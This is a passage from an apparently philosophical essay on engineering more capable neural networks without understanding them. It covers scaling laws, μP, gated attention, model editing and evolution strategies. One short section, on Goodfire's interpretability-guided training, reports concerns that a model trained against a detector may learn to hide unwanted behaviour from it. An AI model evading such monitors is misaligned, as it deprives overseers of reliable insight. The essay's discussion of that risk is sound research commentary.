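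A fall of 0.088 from a hundredfold increase in computation raises the typical probability that the network gives to the right token from 13.9 to 15.2 per cent. Even an ideal predictor would reach only 16.2 per cent. The gains multiply over a text, so for a paragraph of 100 tokens, the larger network would typically give the actual wording about 6,400 times the probability that the smaller one would.

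### Predicting a better network

Before Chinchilla, developers mostly followed an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020). Under that law, a developer with ten times the computation should make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed the difference partly to Kaplan and colleagues using the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be.

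From this, they predicted that a network a quarter the size of Gopher, trained on more than four times as much text, would do better for the same computation. Gopher had 280 billion weights and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher and several other large networks across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

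The researchers set out to make a better network, had evidence that their method would produce one, and were right. Their method included no explanation of how a network answers an exam question, so they expected the improvement without knowing its mechanism. If premise 2 is read as a claim about expected improvement, it can't be true of every step in capability, because this step is a counterexample.

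The re-estimated constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to check the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered about 240 results from the colours of the dots in a published graph. The published formula fitted those results badly. The program that fitted the original constants had stopped too early because it averaged quantities it should have summed, and rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse. A lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed why the program had stopped early.

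The faulty constants implied that a network of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but the researchers had used 20. Their two other methods of estimating the best ratio both supported 20, as does the corrected formula. One of those methods, the experiment with nine budgets, largely consisted of training many networks and seeing which did best. The researchers built the right network even though their paper contained a wrong formula, which makes Chinchilla a clear example of engineering by result.

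Others have since arrived at nearly the same recipe. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results from a different collection of text and found that 70.0 billion weights and 1.37 trillion tokens were best for Gopher's budget. However, the fit assumed that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, which weakens this support.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why the best number of tokens per weight hardly changes with the computation budget. This number is proportional to the computation raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is near zero because α and β are close. With the 2024 constants the power is about −0.025, so a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the best number of tokens per weight by only about 11 per cent.

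Developers often depart from the recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller network with much more training, because it costs less to run.

### From lower error to greater ability

Developers can therefore lower a network's error by increasing its scale. But Chiang asked about intelligence, which is not a variable in the scaling law. The law predicts a network's average error on text, but not which abilities the network will have at a given error.

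The connection between a model's error and its benchmark scores can be loose. With the 2024 constants, the formula gives Gopher an error of 2.00 and Chinchilla an error of 1.97, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. Another fall in error of the same size might bring a larger gain, or almost none.

Gradual improvement at single steps can also produce sudden improvement at a whole task. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and one mistake ruins it. A network that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the proof about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only for completed proofs would see the success rate more than triple, although the rate for single steps rose by an eighth.

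The argument that scale will improve abilities extrapolates from past results. Larger networks trained on more text have made fewer prediction errors, and networks with fewer errors have generally done better on tests. This is good evidence about the next step up in scale, but weaker evidence about networks far larger than any tested. Nobody has a formula for the level of error at which a network would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

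Even as a forecast of error, the formula is unreliable far outside the range of the data. The worked case has 700 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as the largest network in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by using smaller training runs to predict the error of large ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in computation grew.

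A newer formula may help. When *Skaling* (2026) fitted the old and new formulas to a full collection of training runs, they were about equally accurate at the far end of the extrapolation. With a different selection from the same collection, the old formula's error there was about six times as large. The figures in the table are best treated as approximate.

#### Diminishing returns

The formula also implies diminishing returns. With the 2024 constants, multiplying both the weights and the tokens by ten, which takes a hundred times the computation, lowers the error by 0.088 the first time, 0.039 the second and 0.017 the third. Only 0.069 of removable error is left after the first increase, so all further scaling combined would lower the error by less than that increase did.

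Further reductions in error take more and more computation, but abilities don't necessarily level off at the same rate. As the proof example shows, the last few mistakes may be the ones that matter most. More computation could therefore reduce error only slightly and still let the system complete many more tasks, but we can't predict from the formula whether it will.

#### Running short of text

Text is a more definite problem. The data term doesn't shrink when the network grows, so a larger network can't make up for a lack of data. If the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the number of weights goes to infinity, the size term vanishes and the error approaches 1.8172 + 0.0752 = 1.8924. That is worse than the 1.8862 of the network with ten times the weights and ten times the text. The 2022 constants lead to the same conclusion, so it doesn't depend on which fit is right.

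Every tenfold increase in size therefore calls for roughly ten times as much text, from 1.4 trillion tokens to 14 trillion and then 140 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger, high-quality datasets to play a key role in further scaling. Their formula applies to networks trained on fresh text throughout, so it doesn't cover a developer who has run out and has to train on the same text again.

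Better text, or letting networks look up stored text, could postpone a shortage of training data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which better text lowered the best number of training tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues describe networks that can look up passages in a large store of text, which they say effectively multiplies the training data by about ten. Both approaches require somebody to improve the method, as Chalmers's argument assumes people will.

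### Whether the growth continues

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even if scale and better methods have reliably improved networks so far, this would not be enough to show that the growth will continue for long. He disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

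Rapid growth often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, since the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one.

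Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained the doubling only with vastly more labour and money. This supports his claim that ideas get harder to find. But progress still continued for over forty years, and the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

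Still, a 33-million-fold increase in transistors has not made computers 33 million times more intelligent, at least in any sense that supports the argument for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. He notes that under scaling laws, too, error falls more slowly than computation rises.

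The result for chess and Go depends on the scale of measurement. Elo points measure players' strength, and a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1, while a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers conceded something similar in 2010, noting that an argument for an explosion that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Neither side can settle much by calling the growth linear or exponential without explaining why that scale is the one that matters.

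Thorstad's objection is most damaging to the part of Chalmers's case that goes beyond AI+. To get to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main example is Alan Turing. Chalmers says Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was relatively small, but it meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important.

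Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so greater intelligence does not guarantee greater design ability. This seems right. Chalmers himself regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and in 2012 he relayed a teacher's parody in which a "superteacher" could teach people to be better teachers than anyone alive, and they could teach still better ones, so there ought to be a teaching explosion.

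But the argument from opacity needs more than Thorstad provides. He says that his reasons don't make the singularity physically impossible, but put the burden of proof on the people who predict it. Premise 5 is also a prediction, that nobody can engineer superintelligence deliberately, and reaching superintelligence slowly would still make it false. Thorstad points out that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. That is too slow to be an explosion, but it would still lead to superintelligence if people kept it up.

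He also allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, which is roughly as far as Chalmers needs an extendible method to go. The two disagree much less about whether people could build AI slightly above human level than about what happens afterwards.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Engineers improved the steam engine for over a century before anyone had a general theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt patented a far more fuel-efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. If premise 2 meant that improving a system requires a general theory of it, Watt's engine would be a counterexample.

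Watt did understand a good deal, though. He realised that Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder on every stroke and then wasted steam heating it up again, so he made the steam condense in a separate vessel. This was much closer to repairing a known fault than to adding weights and text to a network. The steam engine is good evidence that partial understanding can be enough, but it doesn't show that people can improve a system with almost none. Chinchilla is a better example of improvement with that little understanding.

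The early engineers also didn't know that no engine, however well made, could turn more than a certain share of its heat into work. Carnot's theory implied this limit and tied it to the temperatures of the engine's hot and cold parts. Watt could tell that his engine was better than Newcomen's, but not how much further engines could be improved. People who scale up networks are in a similar position even with predicting text. The two estimates of E, the error that no amount of scaling can remove, differ by 0.12. That difference is larger than the reduction in error that a hundredfold increase in computation would bring in the worked case.

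## Improving networks by understanding them

Watt found a fault in Newcomen's engine and redesigned it to remove the fault. Researchers have occasionally improved neural networks in the same way. An explanation found after an improvement may be correct, but it didn't produce the improvement, so judging how much opacity limits this approach requires knowing which came first.

### How a network copies a pattern

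An attention layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. For each token, each head calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value.

1. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for each.
2. It turns the scores into shares that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
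3. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its share.

A token with a high score therefore passes on a lot of its information.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that use this calculation to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Pettigrew" once, and "Mrs" appears again a page later. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so "Pettigrew" carries a mark for "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that mark, so most of its attention goes to "Pettigrew" and it raises the probability of "Pettigrew" as the next token. This can work even for a name that never appeared in training, because the match depends on the token before the name and not on the name's meaning.

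The same paper argues that induction heads play a major role in a broader ability, learning a new pattern or task from the prompt without changing the weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on artificial sequences by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. This is strong evidence that these models rely on induction heads for this task, though the largest model evidently had some other way to do part of it.

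### Better recall in cheaper networks

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Recurrent networks avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary and updating it at each token. But the summary may no longer contain "Pettigrew" by the time the name is needed.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) tested such networks on the induction pattern. A marker appears in a string of symbols, followed by a particular symbol, and when the marker returns, the network has to produce that symbol. Guessing scores 5 per cent. Small networks with attention scored 100, while two existing attention-free designs, both state-space models, scored 35.6 and 6.8. The researchers concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember what followed an event and to compare tokens across the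 text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both, and it scored 100. They also report that this understanding led to better results on ordinary text. As with Watt, the diagnosis came before the improvement.

But a network that passes an artificial test may still lack the ability in real text. *Zoology* (2023) compared attention networks with gated convolutions, a family of attention-free networks that could already solve an artificial recall test perfectly. At 70 million to 360 million weights, gated convolutions still predicted real text less well than attention networks. Recall accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average, and there was no gap on tokens that didn't need recall.

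To measure this, researchers need to know which tokens require recall. *Just read twice* (2024) describes one method, which picks out words that complete a pair already seen in the text but rare in the training data, such as "Bergey" in a second mention of "Maison Bergey". A network is unlikely to have memorised the pair, so it has to get the word from the context.

The usual remedy is now a hybrid, which keeps a few attention layers for recall and replaces the rest with layers that need less compute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that even a small fraction of attention layers can close much of the gap. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) likewise cites evidence that long-range recall depends mostly on some of the attention layers, and that most other layers can be swapped for recurrent ones with little loss. Qwen3-Next keeps full attention in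 every fourth layer, as does the later Qwen3.5 family.

Researchers know which ability would suffer if a hybrid had no attention layers, but they cannot work out from this how many to keep. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes the exploration of different layer ratios as empirical and expresses hope that more principled methods will replace it. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) presents one such method, which tests candidate designs on small artificial tasks, including recall, selective copying and compression.

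The gain also depends on the task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of the Qwen3-Next recipe for Mellum 2, a model that completes code in an editor. Every hybrid variant was noticeably slower on short inputs than a network with attention throughout. The report attributes this to immature software and expects the difference to shrink. Hybrids mostly reduce the computation needed for an existing ability, but that can still help capability, since developers can use the saved computation for a larger network or more training.

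### A gate on attention

The shares in an attention head must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. If four tokens all score 0, each gets a quarter, and the head passes on a blend of four irrelevant values. Networks often learn to give the first token a high score instead, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. If that token scores 5 and the other three score 0, its share is 148.4 / (148.4 + 3), or 98 per cent. As long as that token's value contributes little, the head has almost no effect.

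In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tried adding gates to attention. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token, that multiplies part of the layer's calculation. A gate of 0.05 placed after the head turns an output of 10 into 0.5, so the head doesn't need a sink to make its output small. The team compared about 30 variants, with gates in five different places. Gates worked best right after the head adds up the values.

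The main comparison used networks with 15 billion weights, about 2.5 billion of which were active for any one token. The networks were trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU score | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| A gate on each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
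| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| A gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |
| A gate that ignores the text | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% |

The gates in the second row add 201 million weights. Adding the same number of weights as extra query heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.953, so the gates' benefit didn't come just from making the network larger. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million weights and does nearly as well.

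The last two rows test the explanation. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't silence a head, and the sink stays. This gate still works better than no gate, so silencing can't explain all of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rest to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head applies two tables of weights directly one after the other, which can do no more than one combined table. A gate between them keeps the two from merging into one, so the head can calculate more kinds of things.

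This is a good explanation, and the researchers checked it by experiment, but they developed it after a comparison had shown which gate worked best. They had reason to expect that gates might help, since many earlier networks used them, but they chose this one for its results. They also say they have no rigorous account of how sinks affect performance on longer texts, where the benefit was largest. After the team extended the networks to accept 128,000 tokens, the one with gates scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the one without scored 31.7.

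The gain in ordinary prediction varied a lot. In simpler networks with 1.7 billion weights, the same gate lowered perplexity by 0.8 to 3.6 per cent. The smallest improvement came in the run with the most text, 3.5 trillion tokens. Gates also made training more stable, and at one high learning rate the network without them failed to train.

### Setting the learning rate in advance

The learning rate is the step size in gradient descent. Developers of small networks can find a good one by trying several, but training a very large network many times is too expensive. Copying the rate from a small network is also unreliable. In one test with ordinary settings, the best rate shifted about tenfold as the width (the number of activations in a layer) grew from 256 to 8,192.

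*Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives a small example of why. Take a network with one input, one output and *n* activations in between. The first layer multiplies the input by *n* weights, *U*. The second multiplies each result by the matching weight in *V* and adds everything up. The slope of the output with respect to each weight in *V* is proportional to the matching weight in *U*, so one step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of *U* to *V*. For an input of 1, this changes the output by

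(small multiple) × (sum of the squares of the weights in *U*).

If the weights in *U* start out around 1 in size, the sum is about *n*. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the output by about 1 at width 100 and by about 100 at width 10,000, which is far too much. Dividing the second layer's learning rate by 100 when the width grows a hundredfold keeps the change at about 1.

The full set of rules, called μP, also adjusts the starting weights and the other layers' learning rates so that every layer keeps learning at a similar pace. A developer can then tune a small network and copy the settings to a large one. In the paper's largest reported case, the researchers tuned a network with 40 million weights and applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger network beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation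 as the training.

Theory clearly came before practice here, since the paper was the fifth in a series and describes itself as the first major practical result of the earlier, theoretical ones. Later work extended the rules from wider networks to deeper ones, and *Don't be lazy* (2025) reports using 12 to 34 per cent less computation than the previous best method.

The rules cover how to carry settings between networks, but not which settings are good. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple used an evolutionary search to find good settings for a network of 50 million weights, with different values for different parts of the network. They then used scaling rules to transfer the results to training runs with about 600 times the computation. The large network reached the same error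 1.32 times as fast as one with a single set of values. Neither the search nor the rules would have been much use alone, since a search at full size would have taken far too much computation.

#### When the rule works for another reason

The explanation for why μP works may be partly wrong. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested its assumptions in language models of up to about a billion weights. μP's rules assume that a training step, relative to its size, affects a layer's output much more than the existing weights do, and that this difference grows with width. They found that this holds only briefly, at the start of training.

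For the rest of training, they credit weight decay, a common procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of each step relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. Suppose a network becomes 16 times wider, and μP divides its learning rate by 16. If the decay setting stays the same, the relative steps eventually settle at a quarter of their size in the narrower network, as μP prescribes. If the developer also multiplies the decay setting by 16, they settle at the same size as in the narrower network. Learning rates transfer well in the second case, even though it contradicts μP for most of training.

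Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that developers could largely replace it with a schedule that raises the learning rate more slowly at first. If so, the theory was useful even though it misdescribed most of the training. People can engineer networks using a partly wrong theory, as long as they also test the results.

Developers have found the rules useful. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that use variants of μP, and note that Llama 4's developers used an internal technique called MetaP. They have only hints about other commercial models, such as a citation in the GPT-4 report.

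### Prospects for a theory of training

These rules are among the best evidence for a wider scientific theory of neural networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging and will resemble mechanics in physics. They acknowledge that most training methods came from trial and error and that theory still plays little role in daily practice.

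Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". This is consistent with premise 1, because by opacity they mean a lack of access to the code, data and weights. Even with all three, nobody can work out what a large network will learn. They hope to predict overall quantities instead, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

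One example concerns the curvature of the error. For a single weight *w*, measured from a nearby minimum, the error is roughly ½*sw*², where *s* is the curvature, and the slope is *sw*. A step with learning rate *η* changes *w* to (1 − *ηs*)*w*. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 30, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so it overshoots the minimum but ends up closer. With a curvature of 50, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5 and lands further away. Steps move away from the minimum when the curvature exceeds 2/*η*, which here is 40. When researchers train real networks on all the data at each step, the largest curvature typically rises to about this threshold and stays there. Researchers noticed this pattern before they explained how overshooting pushes the network back towards flatter regions.

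A theory of overall quantities is still far from explaining abilities. No framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in a scaling law from the data and the architecture. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) does offer a theory of how training produces induction heads, but only for a minimal task and a modified network. It shows that training in this setting can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, three of which account for the head's appearance. The paper came three years after researchers described the heads.

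Even μP has gaps. Simon and colleagues note that the theory behind it describes networks of unlimited width and doesn't fully explain why μP works so well on real ones. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) names longer training as another major challenge, and developers usually train larger networks for longer.

Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of effort have failed by arguing that today's networks are recent, the field has grown, and major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are fair reasons to keep trying, but they give little reason to expect success soon. Their better argument is that partial theories are already useful. For example, a rule for setting learning rates helps people train a large language model even though it explains none of the model's abilities.

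### Editing a finished network

People can also change a trained network directly. The simplest way is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the network runs. Researchers can take the direction from a sparse autoencoder, or compute it by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from the average on another.

The two-neuron example of bridges, cheese and Tuesdays shows both the method and its main drawback. A text about bridges puts the point at (1, 0). Adding the cheese direction, (−0.5, 0.87), moves it to (0.5, 0.87), and a later layer detects both concepts. Adding the direction twice instead moves the point to (0, 1.74), and the layer detects only cheese, losing the text's original subject.

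Researchers steered a full commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in this way by turning its features up and down. They had to find the features first, so they needed some understanding of the model before they could edit it. The edits changed what the model talked about or how it behaved, but didn't make it more capable in general.

Engineers can edit a single fact in a network by changing its weights. Part of a layer can work like a lookup table, in which one pattern of activations, the key, leads to another, the value. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and an engineer wants its value to mean Rome instead of Paris. She calculates the difference between the two values and changes the table so that each key's value shifts by this difference multiplied by the key's first coordinate. The Eiffel Tower's value shifts by the whole difference, while the value for an unrelated key, (0,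 1), stays the same. But if the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), its value shifts by 60 per cent of the difference, so the Louvre also drifts towards Rome.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a more careful version on models with up to 6 billion weights. They ran experiments to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) later found that these experiments gave almost no guidance on which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact didn't seem to be, so the method's success didn't come from understanding where the fact was.

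Merging relies on even less understanding. Developers train several copies of one network with different settings, then average each weight across the copies. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, used this method to reach 90.94 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, then a record. In one version, they added a copy to the average only if it raised accuracy on held-out images. Averaging usually fails for networks trained from different random starts, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If one network has weights 4 and 0 where the other has 0 and 4, the average is 2 and 2, which may do neither neuron's job. Knowing this helps developers judge when to try merging, but they still rely on the held-out images to decide what to keep.

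### Interpretability during training

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use its understanding of a network while the network is still learning. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design" and gives a toy example. A network trained on arithmetic explained in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate, when its developers want only the arithmetic.

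The method compares the gradient, the list of slopes that gradient descent uses, with the features from a sparse autoencoder, giving more influence to features that are active on the training text. Suppose arithmetic is the direction (1, 0), pirate talk is (0, 1), and a piece of text pushes the activations by (0.6, 0.8). The developers can then see that the text teaches more pirate talk than arithmetic. Goodfire reports that deleting the 0.8 doesn't keep the model from learning pirate talk, because training finds another way to represent it. The company says that other algorithms do let developers choose what the model learns from the text.

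Goodfire also claims to have reduced hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. It trains a detector on the model's activations and rewards the model when the detector finds fewer hallucinations. The model might learn to evade the detector, so Goodfire runs the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. The company says this approach kept working over billions of tokens of training.

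These are a company's claims about its own product. *Don't Fight Backprop*, the page for a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two people from Goodfire, says the company had just raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire acknowledges that the work is at an early stage and that its techniques can so far shape only fairly simple behaviour. Its example also relies on sparse autoencoders, so it shares their weaknesses, including poor recovery of known features in synthetic tests.

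Critics worry that the method will make its own interpretability tools less reliable. A LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, gives the usual warning that a model trained against a detector of bad thoughts learns to have them in a form the detector misses. The post says that choosing between parts of the gradient may be different, but is unsure whether the difference matters. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, which would help only if the two sets don't share blind spots.

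Even if the method works, most of what Goodfire describes is choosing what a network learns from its data. Goodfire also predicts that networks will need fewer examples, which would be a gain in capability, but it gives no measurement of that gain.

### The bitter lesson

A more basic objection to this approach comes from Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have won by a large margin over methods that build in human insight.

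He gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Most researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into human knowledge of the game, which proved irrelevant or worse. Success came about 20 years after chess, from search and from learning by self-play.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later did better still with even less human knowledge.
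- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks have dropped nearly all of that.

Sutton thinks the mistake keeps recurring because projects are short. The available computation hardly changes over a couple of years, so adding human knowledge is the best way to improve a program in that time. Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper, but methods built around human knowledge level off, and their complexity makes it harder to use the extra computation. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

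Sutton's cases are persuasive against building knowledge of a subject into a system, but less so against using knowledge of how networks train. Nobody now builds a good language model by writing down grammar. μP, however, contains no facts about language and is meant to help developers use more computation well. Vision also supports general methods only in part. Sutton acknowledges that the networks of the time kept convolution, which applies the same small set of weights everywhere in an image. People built that in because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

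Goodfire makes a similar defence, saying it wants to guide learning rather than write human rules into the network. This is less convincing, because someone still has to label the features and decide which lessons to keep. If the labels are wrong or too coarse, more computation won't correct them.

So far, Sutton seems right about the relative contributions of understanding and computation. Understanding has produced real improvements, but most are savings of tens of per cent or gains of a few points on a test, while developers have multiplied computation many thousandfold. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach superintelligence mainly through engineering by mechanism. But it doesn't support premise 2, because Sutton's cases count against that premise for the same reason Chinchilla does. The sceptic's remaining reply is that this kind of progress will become too expensive. Sutton's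 essay can't settle that, because it groups search and learning together as ways to use computation, and the two can differ enormously in how much they need.

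## Evolution-like search compared with gradient descent

Two methods can use the same amount of computation but yield very different amounts of information. Premise 3 depends on this difference. The premise is that people who don't understand a network can improve it only by evolution-like search.

### What one test tells the developer

In blind search, a developer changes all of a network's weights at random and tests the result. She gets back a single score, from which she can tell whether the variant is better but not which of the changes helped. Evolution-like search is blind search that starts each round from the best variants so far.

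Gradient descent uses a slope for every weight in the network. A program runs the network on some examples (the forward pass), then works back through the calculation to find the slopes (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so finding the slopes for all the weights in a billion-weight network takes about as much computation as three forward passes, including the initial one.

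In guided search, a test may again return only a score, but whoever proposes the variants adds information by leaving out those unlikely to work. Older self-improving programs had to search through raw weights or low-level code. According to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, language models have drastically narrowed that search.

Neither gradient descent nor guided search requires understanding how weights produce abilities, so premise 3 is false as a claim about which methods exist. A sceptic could still argue that gradient descent will stop helping before it reaches superintelligence, leaving only blind search. How much that would matter depends on how much more computation blind search needs.

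### Estimating a slope from random trials

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that lie between blind search and gradient descent. The original version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. The modern version keeps none of the offspring, but uses their scores to estimate the slope. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, gave the version that later work builds on:

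1. Draw *n* random perturbations. Each is a list with one random number per weight, and the numbers average zero.
2. Multiply each perturbation by a small size, σ, add it to the current weights, and test the network.
3. Multiply each perturbation by the score it earned, take the average, and divide by σ.

As a formula, the estimated slope is

(1/*n*) × sum of [score(*w* + σ*ε*) × *ε*] / σ,

where *w* is the list of weights and *ε* is a perturbation. The developer then moves the weights a short way in that direction.

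The delivery model shows that this works. Its weights were 1 and 3, and its squared error was 25. Take the score to be minus the squared error, so it starts at −25, and let σ be 0.1. The perturbation (1, 1) gives weights of 1.1 and 3.1, a prediction of 5.3 minutes and a score of −22.09, which is 2.91 better than the start. The perturbation (1, −1) gives weights of 1.1 and 2.9 and a score of −24.01, which is 0.99 better. (Using improvements instead of raw scores makes no difference on average, because the perturbations average zero.) The estimate is

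[2.91 × (1, 1) + 0.99 × (1, −1)] / 2 / 0.1 = (19.5, 9.6).

Calculus gave slopes of −20 and −10 for the error, so the true slopes of the score are 20 and 10. Two tests gave close estimates of both without calculus.

It took only two tests because there were only two weights, and because we picked perturbations at right angles to each other. With *d* weights and *n* random trials, the alignment between the estimate and the true slope is roughly

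√(*n* / (*n* + *d*)).

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slope, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the estimate into two parts, which explains the formula. If the score changes in a straight line, the part along the true slope has the same expected size however many trials there are, and we can set that size to 1. The sideways part has a size of about √((*d* − 1)/*n*), because there are *d* − 1 useless directions, and random movements in them partly cancel when we average over more trials. By Pythagoras, the whole estimate has a length of √(1 + (*d* − 1)/*n*), so the alignment is 1 divided by this length.

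In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) checked the formula on a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. They perturbed blocks of 256 weights and compared the slope estimated from 8,192 perturbations with the slope from a backward pass. The formula predicts an alignment of 0.985, and they measured 0.980 to 0.984. The agreement is very good, since they used a kind of perturbation that needs less compute and should do slightly worse.

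For a billion weights, the formula gives these values:

| Trials | Alignment | Angle from the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 89.998° |
| 30 | 0.00017 | 89.99° |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 88.2° |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 45° |
| 10 billion | 0.95 | 17.5° |

A single backward pass gives an alignment of 1 on the examples it uses.

The difference in progress is even larger than the difference in alignment. Moving sideways across a curved surface raises the error, so a badly aligned step also has to be short. If the error curves equally in every direction and each method uses its best step length, the reduction in error from a step is proportional to the square of the alignment, which is *n*/(*n* + *d*). One trial then reduces the error by about a billionth as much as one gradient step. A gradient step takes about as much computation as three trials, so the random method needs roughly 330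 million times as much computation for the same progress.

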